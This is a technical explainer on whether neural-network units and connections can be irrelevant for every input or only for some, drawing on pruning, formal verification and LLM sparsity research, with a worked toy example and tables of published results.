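# Spurious units and connections in trained neural networks: irrelevant for every input, or only for some?

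## What it means for a unit or connection to be spurious

An artificial neural network computes a mathematical function by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements, called units. A training algorithm adjusts the function's parameters in small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Training doesn't check whether each part of the finished network is useful, and engineers can often delete a good share of the parts with little visible damage, which they call pruning. In an early example, *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network until it met a performance criterion, scored each unit for relevance and removed the units that scored lowest, both to improve the network and to understand it.

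A unit or connection is *spurious* if the network's behaviour does not need it. Some neurons are clearly needed. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on 21 language models in which masking as few as three neurons could wreck a model with billions of parameters, and the search found the same neurons whatever text the experimenters used. Other parts can be removed in a test without noticeable harm, but the test covers only some inputs, and the result doesn't show whether the part does nothing or does something that doesn't help. A claim that a part is spurious is incomplete until it specifies which inputs it covers and which of these two cases applies.

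### Units, connections and ablation

A *unit*, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the *bias*), and passes the total through a fixed function. A *connection* is the link along which one unit's output travels to another, and its *weight* is the number that multiplies the output on the way. The fixed function is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

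ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The value that a unit takes on a given input is its *activation*. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a ReLU unit active when this value is above zero and inactive otherwise. An inactive unit sends zero down every outgoing connection, so for that input the rest of the network would compute the same thing without it. A *dead* unit is inactive on all the inputs under consideration, which may be a handful or every possible input.

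Many recent language models replace the ReLU with a smoother function. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods, analyses one such design, in which each unit passes one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Such a unit rarely outputs exactly zero, so for these models "no effect" usually has to mean an effect below some threshold, which someone has to choose.

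*Ablation* means removing a part, or replacing its value, to see how the output changes. The plainest kind sets a unit's activation to zero; other kinds substitute an average value or a value from another input, and the choice can change the verdict. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let g(x) be the output on the same input after the removal of unit u. The effect of the removal is then

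d(u, x) = |f(x) − g(x)|

where the bars mean absolute size or, if the output is a list of numbers, the length of the difference between the two lists. The same formula serves for a connection, or for a set of parts that go together.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, used this quantity to look for neurons that matter to particular human languages. They set a neuron's parameters to zero, measured the length of the change in the model's output vector, and counted the neuron as "activated" if that length reached a threshold. The term is slightly misleading, because a unit can have a large activation in the ordinary sense and still fail their test if nothing downstream uses it.

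### Three claims about removal

With d(u, x) in hand, "removing u makes no difference" splits into three claims:

- **For one input:** d(u, x) = 0 for this x.
- **On average:** E[d(u, x)] ≤ ε, where E is the average over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, and ε is a small tolerance.
- **For every input in a domain:** d(u, x) = 0 for every x in X, where X is the full set of inputs that the claim is meant to cover, seen or unseen.

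The claim about every input is the strongest. If it holds on X, then u has no effect on any single member of X and none on average, under any weighting of the members. Neither of the weaker claims implies it. A unit that does nothing on one photograph may still have an effect on the next, and the average effect can be small even if the effect on some inputs is large. A mean effect of 0.01 could come from an effect of 0.01 on every input, or from an effect of 10 on one input in a thousand and none on the rest.

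If the average size of the effect of removing u is exactly zero, then removing u has no effect anywhere in the domain, provided the distribution gives some probability to every neighbourhood in it. This is because the output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, so if removing u has an effect at one point, it also has an effect at all points close enough to it. In practice, the average is measured on a finite sample and only has to be zero within a tolerance, so the measurement can miss a large effect on rare inputs.

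Test accuracy hides more than an average of d does, because answers that removal makes wrong cancel out answers that it makes right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The compression was largely rounding weights to fewer digits, so this is only indirect evidence about deleting parts. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested pruning itself and found that it does not make every problem harder by the same factor. Some problems stay easy, while the pruned model rarely solves others.

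The claim about every input is much harder to establish than to state. Chen and colleagues define a language-related neuron as one whose removal has a sizeable effect for every input in the language, and they looked for such neurons with 1,000 sentences per language. Because a single counterexample would refute such a claim, testing 1,000 sentences cannot prove it.

"Every input" must mean every valid input, rather than every possible list of numbers. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, point out that a ReLU unit with any non-zero weight will be active for some values of its incoming signals and inactive for others. It can always be inactive only if the values that would activate it never arrive. For a network that reads small images of handwritten digits, they define the valid inputs as all lists of 784 pixel values between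 0 and 1. Nearly all of these look like static, and no user will ever submit them. A unit that matters only on static is therefore not irrelevant for every valid input, although it will appear irrelevant in any test that uses real digits.

### A network with six units

A toy example keeps these claims apart. The network below takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and its output is

y = u1 + 5u2 + 10u3 + 2u4 + u5 − u6

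The table shows the effect of setting each unit to zero at three inputs. The last column shows the effect averaged uniformly over the *unit square*, the points where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1.

| Part removed | Activation | d at (0.5, 0.5) | d at (0.5, 1) | d at (2, 2) | Average d on the unit square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | ReLU(x1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| u2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
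| u3 | ReLU(x2 − 0.9) | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0.05 |
| u4 | 1 (constant) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u5 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| u6 | ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| u5 and u6 together | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all six units in place, the output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.5. At (0.5, 1) it is 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 3.5. At (2, 2) it is 2 + 5 + 11 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 20.

Inside the unit square, x1 + x2 is at most 2, so the input to u2's ReLU is at most −1 and the unit is always inactive. This argument covers every input in the square, including those never tested. But when x1 + x2 exceeds 3, the unit becomes active, and at (2, 2) it supplies a quarter of the output. So u2 is irrelevant for every input in the unit square, but not for every input in a larger domain that includes (2, 2).

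Unit u3 is a harder case because the inputs that activate it lie inside the square. It is active only where x2 exceeds 0.9, a strip covering a tenth of the area. Its average effect is 0.05, a tenth of u1's, so an engineer who pruned by average effect would remove u3 well before u1. But at the top edge of the square, where x2 = 1, removing u3 changes the output by 1, as much as removing u1 ever does there. Someone who checked 20 random points would have about a 12 percent chance of missing this strip and might then report that u3 does nothing, which is true for most individual inputs.

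According to the table, u4 is the most important unit in the square, since setting it to zero lowers y by 2 everywhere. But u4 has the same value on every input, so deleting it and adding a bias of 2 to the output leaves y unchanged. The forum post *Train first VS prune first in neural networks* uses a similar method. When it deletes a unit, it adjusts the biases by that unit's average value on the training data, so deleting a constant unit doesn't change the network's behaviour.

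The last two units are copies of each other with opposite signs. Deleting either one shifts the output on the square by x1 + x2, which on average is twice the effect of deleting u1, but deleting both changes nothing on any input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, build a similar case out of logic gates, where removing any one of three components spoils the result but removing a certain two of them together does not. A search that tries removing parts one at a time will keep both members of such a pair.

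On the unit square, then, two units and a constant do all the work: y = ReLU(x1) + 10 ReLU(x2 − 0.9) + 2.

The same is true of connections, though what holds for a unit may not hold for each of its connections. Cutting the link from x2 to u2 changes nothing for inputs in the square, because u2 becomes ReLU(x1 − 3), which is still zero there. Cutting the link from x2 to u5 lowers the output by x2. Cutting the link from x2 to u6 as well restores the output, because the two changes cancel.

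### No effect, unhelpful effect, spurious correlation

All of this concerns only whether a part changes the output. To tell whether the change is an improvement, one also needs to know the right answer. If the right answer is x1 + 2 throughout the unit square, deleting u3 removes the network's only source of error. If the right answer really does climb steeply once x2 passes 0.9, deleting u3 introduces an error where there was none, even though the values of d are the same as in the first case.

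*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer network, distinguishes a weight's *effectiveness*, the size of its effect on the model's outputs, from its *helpfulness*, the average change in the loss when the experimenters ablate it. A rise in the loss means the weight was helping, and a fall means it was doing harm. Only a weight that affects the outputs can help or harm, and one with a large effect can do either. The study found that a single weight typically helps on some pieces of text and hurts on others, so helpfulness, like irrelevance, has to be defined over a stated set of inputs.

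Larger models have spurious units too. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) identified neurons with a strong influence on a model's most confident answer and deleted a share of them from a single layer, using about ten examples of the task to choose the layer and the share. This raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 44.90 to 49.68 percent. The deleted neurons were not idle, since Ali and colleagues selected them for their influence. They explain that the neurons encode patterns that helped on earlier data but mislead on the new task.

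This is close to a third use of the word, *spurious correlation*, which is probably the most common in machine learning. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) gives the standard example. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can learn to answer "waterbird" when it detects water. The correlation is spurious because the background doesn't determine whether a bird is a waterbird. A unit that responds to water still has a strong effect on the output. It pushes the output towards the right answer on most of the training photographs, but reduces accuracy on photographs of waterbirds standing on land.

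Zheng and colleagues' method relies on this activity. It flags a unit if, within a class, the unit's median activation is higher on examples the classifier gets wrong than on those it gets right. It then silences the flagged units and retrains the final layer. The researchers expect better results on the group of photographs the classifier handles worst, but slightly lower average accuracy. They would have little reason to expect that loss if the flagged units did nothing. A unit can thus carry a spurious correlation without being spurious in the sense of having no effect.

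### Three views

Researchers can accept every definition above and still disagree about which claim is worth making.

Researchers in exact compression and formal verification of networks tend to hold that a unit or connection can be irrelevant for every input in a stated domain, and that showing this requires a proof over the whole domain. Serra and colleagues prove this for units that are always inactive.

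Researchers who study efficient inference, or who measure how much of a model each prediction uses, tend to hold that a part is irrelevant only relative to an input or a set of inputs. This view fits the finding by Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues in *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) that language models shift between sparse and dense processing from one input to the next.

Many interpretability researchers, including Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the features a network represents and the weights between those features, rather than single units. They reason that a network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so one unit serves several features, and judging whether the unit is spurious lumps together the separate roles of those features.

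## The view that some units are irrelevant for every input

The best argument for this view rests on mathematical proofs, which do not depend on which inputs were tested. Sometimes the weights alone are enough to prove that a smaller network would compute the same function on every possible input. In other cases, a computer can prove that a unit stays inactive for every input in a stated domain.

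### Redundancy that shows in the weights

The idea began as a rule of thumb. In *Neural Net Pruning: Why and How* (1988), Sietsma and Dow had a network's designer inspect it after training and choose which units to remove. The designer could delete any unit that gave the same output for every training pattern and adjust the thresholds of the units it fed. The designer could also merge two units whose outputs were always identical or opposite by combining their outgoing weights. In a demonstration, the pruned networks solved the task and generalised well, but networks that started at the same small size could not learn it reliably. So a unit may help during training even if the trained network doesn't need it.

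These rules cover the training patterns and nothing else. Sussmann removed that restriction in 1992 for one kind of network. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates Sussmann's theorem for a network with one input x, one output, and a single layer of h units between them:

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

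Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Unit i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is the bias of the output. Sussmann proved that a network with fewer units can compute exactly the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- aᵢ = 0 for some unit i. Nothing downstream receives the unit's output, so it can simply go.
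- bᵢ = 0 for some unit i. The unit always outputs tanh(cᵢ), so one can delete it and add aᵢ tanh(cᵢ) to d.
- bᵢ = bⱼ and cᵢ = cⱼ for two different units. They are copies, so one can delete unit i and add aᵢ to aⱼ.
- bᵢ = −bⱼ and cᵢ = −cⱼ for two different units. Each outputs the negative of the other, so one can delete unit i and subtract aᵢ from aⱼ.

The function f(x) = 1 + 3 tanh(2x + 1) + 2 tanh(−2x − 1) + 4 tanh(0x + 0.5) has three tanh units. The second unit is the negative of the first and the third is constant, so for every real number x the function simplifies to tanh(2x + 1) + 2.85 (with the constant rounded), which needs only one unit.

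The "if" half of the theorem is simple algebra. The "only if" half makes the theorem powerful because it shows that when none of the four conditions holds, no rearrangement can reduce the number of units. A finite check of the weights therefore settles a question about infinitely many inputs. But the theorem concerns how many units the function needs, which isn't quite the same as whether a given unit has an effect. Deleting one of two copies changes the output unless someone also adjusts the other copy's outgoing weight. Since either copy can be deleted, it makes no sense to ask which one is spurious.

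Networks of this kind also suit the view because tanh is analytic, so its values on any short interval determine its values everywhere. If two tanh networks agree exactly on some interval, they therefore agree on the whole real line. So a tanh unit that is exactly redundant for inputs between 0 and 1 is also redundant at 2, whereas the ReLU unit u2 in the toy example above was needed there.

Exact redundancy is rare. Each of Sussmann's conditions requires some number to be exactly zero or two pairs of numbers to match exactly, which would almost never happen with weights drawn at random from a continuous range. Farrugia-Roberts calls the networks that meet the conditions a vanishing minority, but adds that training doesn't pick weights at random and may favour simple solutions. Exact redundancy appears to be rare in deeper networks too. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*,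 Fefferman and Markel consider tanh networks with many layers and without certain coincidences in their weights, such as zeros and simple ratios. If two such networks have the same output, they are the same network up to a relabelling, so neither can be smaller.

A network may also be nearly compressible, meaning that its weights lie close to those of a compressible network. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) gives a quick method for finding some such networks in the single-layer case. It also proves that deciding whether a network lies within a given distance of one that needs at most a given number of units is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds them quickly in every case.

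### Proving that a ReLU unit never fires

The view is more plausible for ReLU units, because a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its total is zero or negative. If the total stays in that range for all valid inputs, the unit always outputs zero, and this requires no coincidence among the weights. Serra and colleagues call such a unit *stably inactive*.

Proving this requires finding the largest total the unit can receive, or at least an upper bound on it. This is easy in the first layer. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the total is largest when the inputs with positive weights are 1 and the rest are 0, so the maximum is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. For u2 in the toy example, this gives −3 + 1 + 1 = −1.

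In later layers this method still never labels a relevant unit irrelevant, but it can miss a unit that is irrelevant. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(1 − x), and a third adds their outputs and subtracts 1.5. Each of the first two outputs can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the third unit's total, and the method can't rule out that the unit fires. But the two outputs always sum to 1, so the total is always −0.5 and the third unit is inactive for every valid x.

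To catch cases like this, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, turn the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let g be the total that a unit receives and h its output. The program gives each unit a switch z, which is either 0 or 1, and a variable s for the amount by which g falls below zero:

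g = h − s,  0 ≤ h ≤ Hz,  0 ≤ s ≤ S(1 − z)

H and S are constants at least as large as the maximum values of h and s. When z = 1, s must be 0, so h = g, and when z = 0, h must be 0, so g = −s. These constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, so a standard solver can search the whole domain for the input that maximizes g. The solver can often stop before finding the maximum, because an upper bound on g below zero proves that the unit is inactive for every input in the domain, and a single input with positive g proves that it is not.

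The same program can also search for the smallest total. If that is positive, the unit is always active and its ReLU has no effect. Such a unit usually still matters to the output, but other always-active units in the layer can replace it if its incoming weights are a linear combination of theirs.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width. The researchers trained some of them with *ℓ1 regularisation*, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes weights towards zero. The mild penalty in the table improved accuracy in preliminary trials, and the strong penalty is five times as large. Each row gives averages over 31 networks.

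| Units per hidden layer | Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Units removed | Share of hidden units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 96.68 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| 25 | mild | 97.24 | 4.2 of 50 | 8.3 |
| 25 | strong | 95.76 | 10.8 of 50 | 22 |
| 50 | none | 97.62 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| 50 | mild | 97.81 | 15.1 of 100 | 15.1 |
| 50 | strong | 96.05 | 29.4 of 100 | 29.4 |
| 100 | none | 98.00 | 0 of 200 | 0 |
| 100 | mild | 98.14 | 29.7 of 200 | 14.9 |
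| 100 | strong | 97.14 | 61.6 of 200 | 30.8 |

The rows with a mild penalty best support the view. These networks were more accurate than the unpenalised ones, yet up to 15 percent of their hidden units were provably unnecessary for every possible image, including static. In 93 networks trained in the ordinary way, without a penalty, the method found no units to remove. So units that are irrelevant for every input do exist, but in these experiments they appeared only when training encouraged them. Some units in the unpenalised networks may be irrelevant for every image that looks like a digit, but proving that would require a mathematical description of what looks like a digit, which is much harder to write down than a box of pixel values.

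The early method solved separate optimisation problems for each unit. In 2021 Serra and colleagues replaced these with a single program that looks for one input at a time, chosen to put as many units as possible into a state (active or inactive) they had not been in for any earlier input. The method then crosses those units off the list of candidates. Once the solver proves that no remaining input would eliminate any more, every unit still on the list is stable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the new method was 183 times faster than its predecessor at the median, and it could handle networks with two layers of 800 units within minutes. With a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, it removed about 20 percent of the units and 40 percent of the connections from MNIST networks, and up to 56 percent of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. These connections were unnecessary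 for every valid input.

### Why a silent unit may not be dead

Before starting the solver, Serra and colleagues run the training set through the network. Any unit that is active on one training image and inactive on another can't be stable, so they rule it out. This step takes seconds and makes the whole procedure about three times faster on MNIST. A unit that is inactive on every training image remains a candidate, and the solver still has to check whether some other input activates it.

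Published counts of dead neurons in language models generally count neurons that never activated on a sample of text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita and colleagues studied models with up to 66 billion parameters from OPT, a family that uses ReLU units. In some layers of the largest model they studied, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. This makes those neurons good candidates for removal, but it doesn't show that they are silent on every input.

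A unit that never fires on a large sample of inputs may still fire on others. If a unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent through n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million draws and p equal to three in a million, that chance is about 5 percent. A million silent draws are therefore good evidence that the unit fires on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the same kind. They don't show that it never fires, they don't limit how large its effect is when it does, and they are weak evidence about text from a different source. The evidence is also weaker than a raw count of words suggests, because neighbouring words in a document aren't independent draws. No one could test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten pieces.

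*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measures the gap between irrelevance on a test set and irrelevance for every input in a small example, though it studies a classifier's inputs and not its internal units. The classifier is a decision tree that recognises digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct test inputs, eleven of the blocks were enough to recover every prediction. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, fifteen are needed. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. So of the five blocks that looked irrelevant on the test set, only one was irrelevant for every input. Simas didn't have to try all 4.3 billion inputs, because a decision tree divides them into a manageable number of boxes and gives every input in a box the same prediction, a shortcut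 seldom available for neural networks.

### Circuits with a certificate

Stable inactivity is a strict standard. It excludes units that sometimes activate but barely change the output, and pairs of units that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove a weaker kind of irrelevance, which applies to whole groups of parts together.

They start from a *circuit*, a part of the network that is meant to reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Let G be the full network and C the circuit, with everything outside C held at fixed values, which in their main experiments are zeros. The circuit is *input-robust* on a domain Z, with tolerance δ, if

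‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the full network. Put in terms of removal, deleting everything outside C at once changes the output by no more than δ at any point of Z. The domain consists of small regions around a few chosen images. Each region contains every image that differs from the chosen one by at most ε in any pixel, so it holds infinitely many images, though they all look much alike.

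Software for verifying neural networks normally takes one network and checks one property of its output. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the network, freeze the parts of the copy that lie outside C, and join the copy and the original into a single network that feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. The verifier then searches for an input in Z where the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that there is none, the circuit is certified. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds on the possible outputs, and divides the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose to decide.

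To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and go through its parts from the last layers to the first, removing a part whenever the verifier certifies that what remains is still within the tolerance. For comparison, they run the same search with an ordinary test in place of the verifier, which checks the tolerance only on the chosen images themselves.

The study used four networks. Three classify images of MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German road signs (GTSRB), and the fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. The parts are single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it amounts to many units. The study ran at least 100 searches on each network, with three test images per search.

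| Network | Parts | Parts kept, ordinary test | Parts kept, certified | Ordinary circuits that stayed within tolerance (%) | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 3 minutes |

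The certified circuits stayed within tolerance 100 percent of the time, as the certificate guarantees. On average, they kept only one to three more parts than the ordinary circuits, and they still left out more than two thirds of the filters in the CIFAR-10 network. Hadad and colleagues have therefore proved that many parts are dispensable within those small regions.

An ordinary circuit fails if the verifier finds even one point in the regions where the difference exceeds δ, and the search that produced the circuit had tested only three images. The ordinary circuits' poor results therefore show that three images are far too few, but not how a search that tested thousands of points around each image would have done.

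The certified circuits grow substantially as the regions get larger. On MNIST, they had 14.5 neurons on average with ε = 0.005, and 28.8, most of the network, with ε = 0.05, which is a twentieth of the range from black to white. For TaxiNet, the average certified circuit kept 7.9 of the 8 filters at ε = 0.01. Some of this growth may come from the verifier, since larger regions are harder to check and a part can stay in the circuit because the verifier failed to prove it irrelevant. But larger regions also contain more inputs on which a part could matter. If so many parts become necessary within a few percent of three images, it is hard to be confident that many would stay irrelevant for every image the network might receive.

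The size of the certified circuit also depends on the tolerance, δ. For MNIST, δ was 2.0, measured on the correct digit's raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. This is generous, since a change of 2.0 multiplies or divides the odds of the correct digit by e², or about 7.4, if the other scores stay the same. Tightening δ to 0.5 raised the average certified circuit from 15.8 neurons to 22.0, and loosening it to 3.0 lowered it to 12.3. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 12.0 neurons were enough. A neuron can thus affect how much a digit wins by without affecting which digit wins.

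Zero is only one possible replacement for the removed parts' values, and the rest of the network may seldom receive it from them. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits against every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs in the domain. If the parts are irrelevant, none of these combinations should disturb the output on the chosen images. Between 38 and 58 percent of the circuits found by the usual zeroing method passed this test, depending on the network. Circuits found by searching with the verifier always passed and were about the same size.

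### What such proofs cost

On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 40 seconds per filter, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second for all 72. Better software and faster hardware will shorten the certified search, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that proofs about every input will stay slow in the worst case.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find a *sufficient circuit*, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own. In the local version of the problem, the circuit must stay within a given size and reproduce the output for one given input. This problem is NP-complete. In the global version, the circuit must stay within the given size and reproduce the output for every possible input. That problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists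 believe to be harder still.

The difference is in how hard it is to check an answer. One can check a circuit proposed for a single input by running it and the network on that input and comparing the results. Checking a circuit proposed for every input means ruling out a counterexample anywhere in the domain, which is itself a hard problem, and the search has to do this while also choosing among an enormous number of possible circuits. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap helps to explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset so often fail elsewhere. They also prove that the problem stays hard for shallow networks, and that several standard kinds of approximation don't make it tractable.

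A defender of the view has two good replies. First, the view doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Showing that a particular unit is irrelevant requires ruling out counterexamples for that unit, but not searching through every possible circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that a related task, checking that the output survives the removal of any few units from a given set, becomes manageable for a single input when the set is small. For every input, they can show this only if the number of input units is also small, so the result is of little help for networks that read images. Second, the hardness results describe the worst case. The problem that Serra and colleagues worked on also has no known fast general solution, yet their solvers finished within minutes on networks with 1,600 hidden units.

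Irrelevance for every input can even be easier to check than irrelevance for one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study which input features, such as the pixels of an image, a network can do without. For networks built from ordinary layers of units, deciding whether a feature is redundant for every input is strictly easier than deciding whether it is redundant for one particular prediction. The order is reversed for deciding whether a feature is *necessary*. Bassan and colleagues think questions about every input are easier largely because only one minimal set of features suffices over all inputs, whereas a single prediction may have exponentially many such sets. A sufficient set is minimal if it would no longer suffice after removing any of its features.

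There is a reason to doubt that this carries over to units. Simas shows that having only one smallest set depends on being able to combine the inputs' values freely, and that several different sets can appear when some combinations are missing. Unlike pixels, the units inside a network can't vary independently, because they all compute their values from the same input. In the logic-gate network that Hadad and colleagues use as an illustration, one component reproduces the output by itself, and so does a pair that doesn't include it, so whether a component in that pair can be removed without changing the output depends on which others have already been removed.

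Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can now handle some networks of around a million parameters, but that transformers, the design behind today's language models, remain a major challenge. Their own largest network has 72 filters. At 40 seconds per unit, checking a million units once would take more than a year, even if the proof for each unit got no harder as the network grew.

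## The view that irrelevance is relative to the input

Engineers can measure which units a large language model could lose without changing its output on a given input, but no one has proved which units it could lose without changing its output on any input. In some models, most units can be removed for a given input, and which ones can be removed varies from one input to the next. This is the main evidence for the view that a unit can be called irrelevant only relative to a particular input or set of inputs. In the toy network above, u3 has no effect for inputs in nine tenths of the unit square but matters as much as u1 at the top edge. Supporters of this view think large models contain many units like u3.

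### Skipping different units for each input

A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has two parts. The *attention* part consists of *heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The *feed-forward* part contains thousands of ordinary units and works on one token at a time.

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how many heads and units a single input needs. They ran each input twice through OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. In the first pass they recorded which heads and feed-forward units produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The two passes gave similar predictions or task performance, even though in the second they skipped up to 80 percent of the heads and 95 percent of the feed-forward units on average.

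Liu and colleagues found that different inputs use different parts of the model, so an engineer could not simply delete a head that one input can skip, because the next input may need it. They also tried choosing the parts from the current token alone, without its context, and accuracy fell even when they skipped only half of the model. The parts that a token needs therefore depend on the text around it.

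The two-pass test saves no work, because the first pass runs the whole model. To gain speed, the researchers trained small networks to predict which parts each layer would need. With these predictors, the largest OPT model could skip 75 percent of its heads and units with no loss of average accuracy, and it generated text about twice as fast as it did with a leading software library. But OPT uses ReLU units, whose outputs are often exactly zero. On BLOOM, which uses a smoother activation function, the researchers skipped only 30 percent of the feed-forward units, and they attribute the difference to that function.

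### The set changes as the model writes

A model answers a prompt one token at a time, and each new token changes the input. An engineer might choose units by their activity on the prompt and use only those for the whole answer. Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, found that this fails when the text changes subject, because units that were inactive on the prompt can become critical later. They call this *knowledge drift*. In one example, the unpruned model moved to a new subject between its 425th and 475th tokens, and its attention outputs changed sharply. In the pruned model, the attention outputs changed less and the text became incoherent. The researchers attribute the incoherence to the feed-forward layers, which had lost the units needed to write about the new subject while attention was steering the text towards it. Their method monitors the attention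 outputs and chooses the units again when those outputs change enough.

The ranking of units changes only partly from token to token, though. In *POP*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ranked the feed-forward units of Llama 3.1 8B by importance on the prompt, then tracked the ranking at each token. Units moved up and down, but the order stayed close to the original, and a substantial share of the top half remained there. The changes mattered most for units of middling importance. Their method therefore always keeps the top group, always skips the bottom group, and chooses among the units in between at every token.

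A fixed choice can do much more damage on long answers. Chen, Shin and colleagues report that a method which removes the same 20 percent of LLaMA-2-7B for every input preserved 98 percent of its performance on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only 35 percent on MBPP, where the model has to write programs. The tests also differ in subject, so answer length may not be the whole explanation.

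Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted a unit as important at a token if its activation exceeded 5 percent of the norm of the layer's activation vector. Between 72 and 76 percent of the important units became important again later, after a median gap of 21 to 23 tokens.

They also measured accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, where one of their models averaged 72.7 percent when intact. With half of its feed-forward units removed, chosen by their activity on the prompt, it averaged 14.6 percent. When the researchers updated the choice about every 20 tokens, the average was 54.0 percent if they also took into account which units had been important earlier, and 45.3 percent if they did not. In all of these tests, the model worked on four problems at a time, using the same units for all four.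 The rankings use activity as a stand-in for need, but the drop in accuracy is direct evidence that some of the removed units were needed.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, looked for units that are always in use by silencing weak activations at each token and measuring the share of units that stayed active on every token of a sequence. This share cannot rise as the sequence grows, since silencing a unit on one token excludes it, but it fell quickly, at a roughly exponential rate.

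### How much of a model one prediction needs

Kervadec and colleagues measured how much of a language model each prediction uses. They tested 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 20 words each.

They treat a model's work on a fragment as a graph. Each node is the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer, and each *edge* adds something to such a list. There is an edge for every combination of an attention head and a token it reads from, and a single edge for the whole feed-forward part. *Residual* edges carry a token's existing list forward unchanged. A *trace* is a subset of the edges, and the researchers extract and check it in four steps:

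1. Run the full model on the fragment and score each edge by the sum of the absolute values of the numbers it carries.
2. Start at the final output and keep every incoming edge whose score reaches a threshold. Do the same at the nodes where those edges begin, and so on back to the input.
3. Set all the other edges to zero and compare the resulting prediction with the full model's.
4. Repeat with 15 thresholds, which give traces ranging from a few edges to almost the whole graph.

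The comparison in the third step uses the *total variation distance* between the two predictions:

δ = ½ Σ |P_G(v) − P_T(v)|

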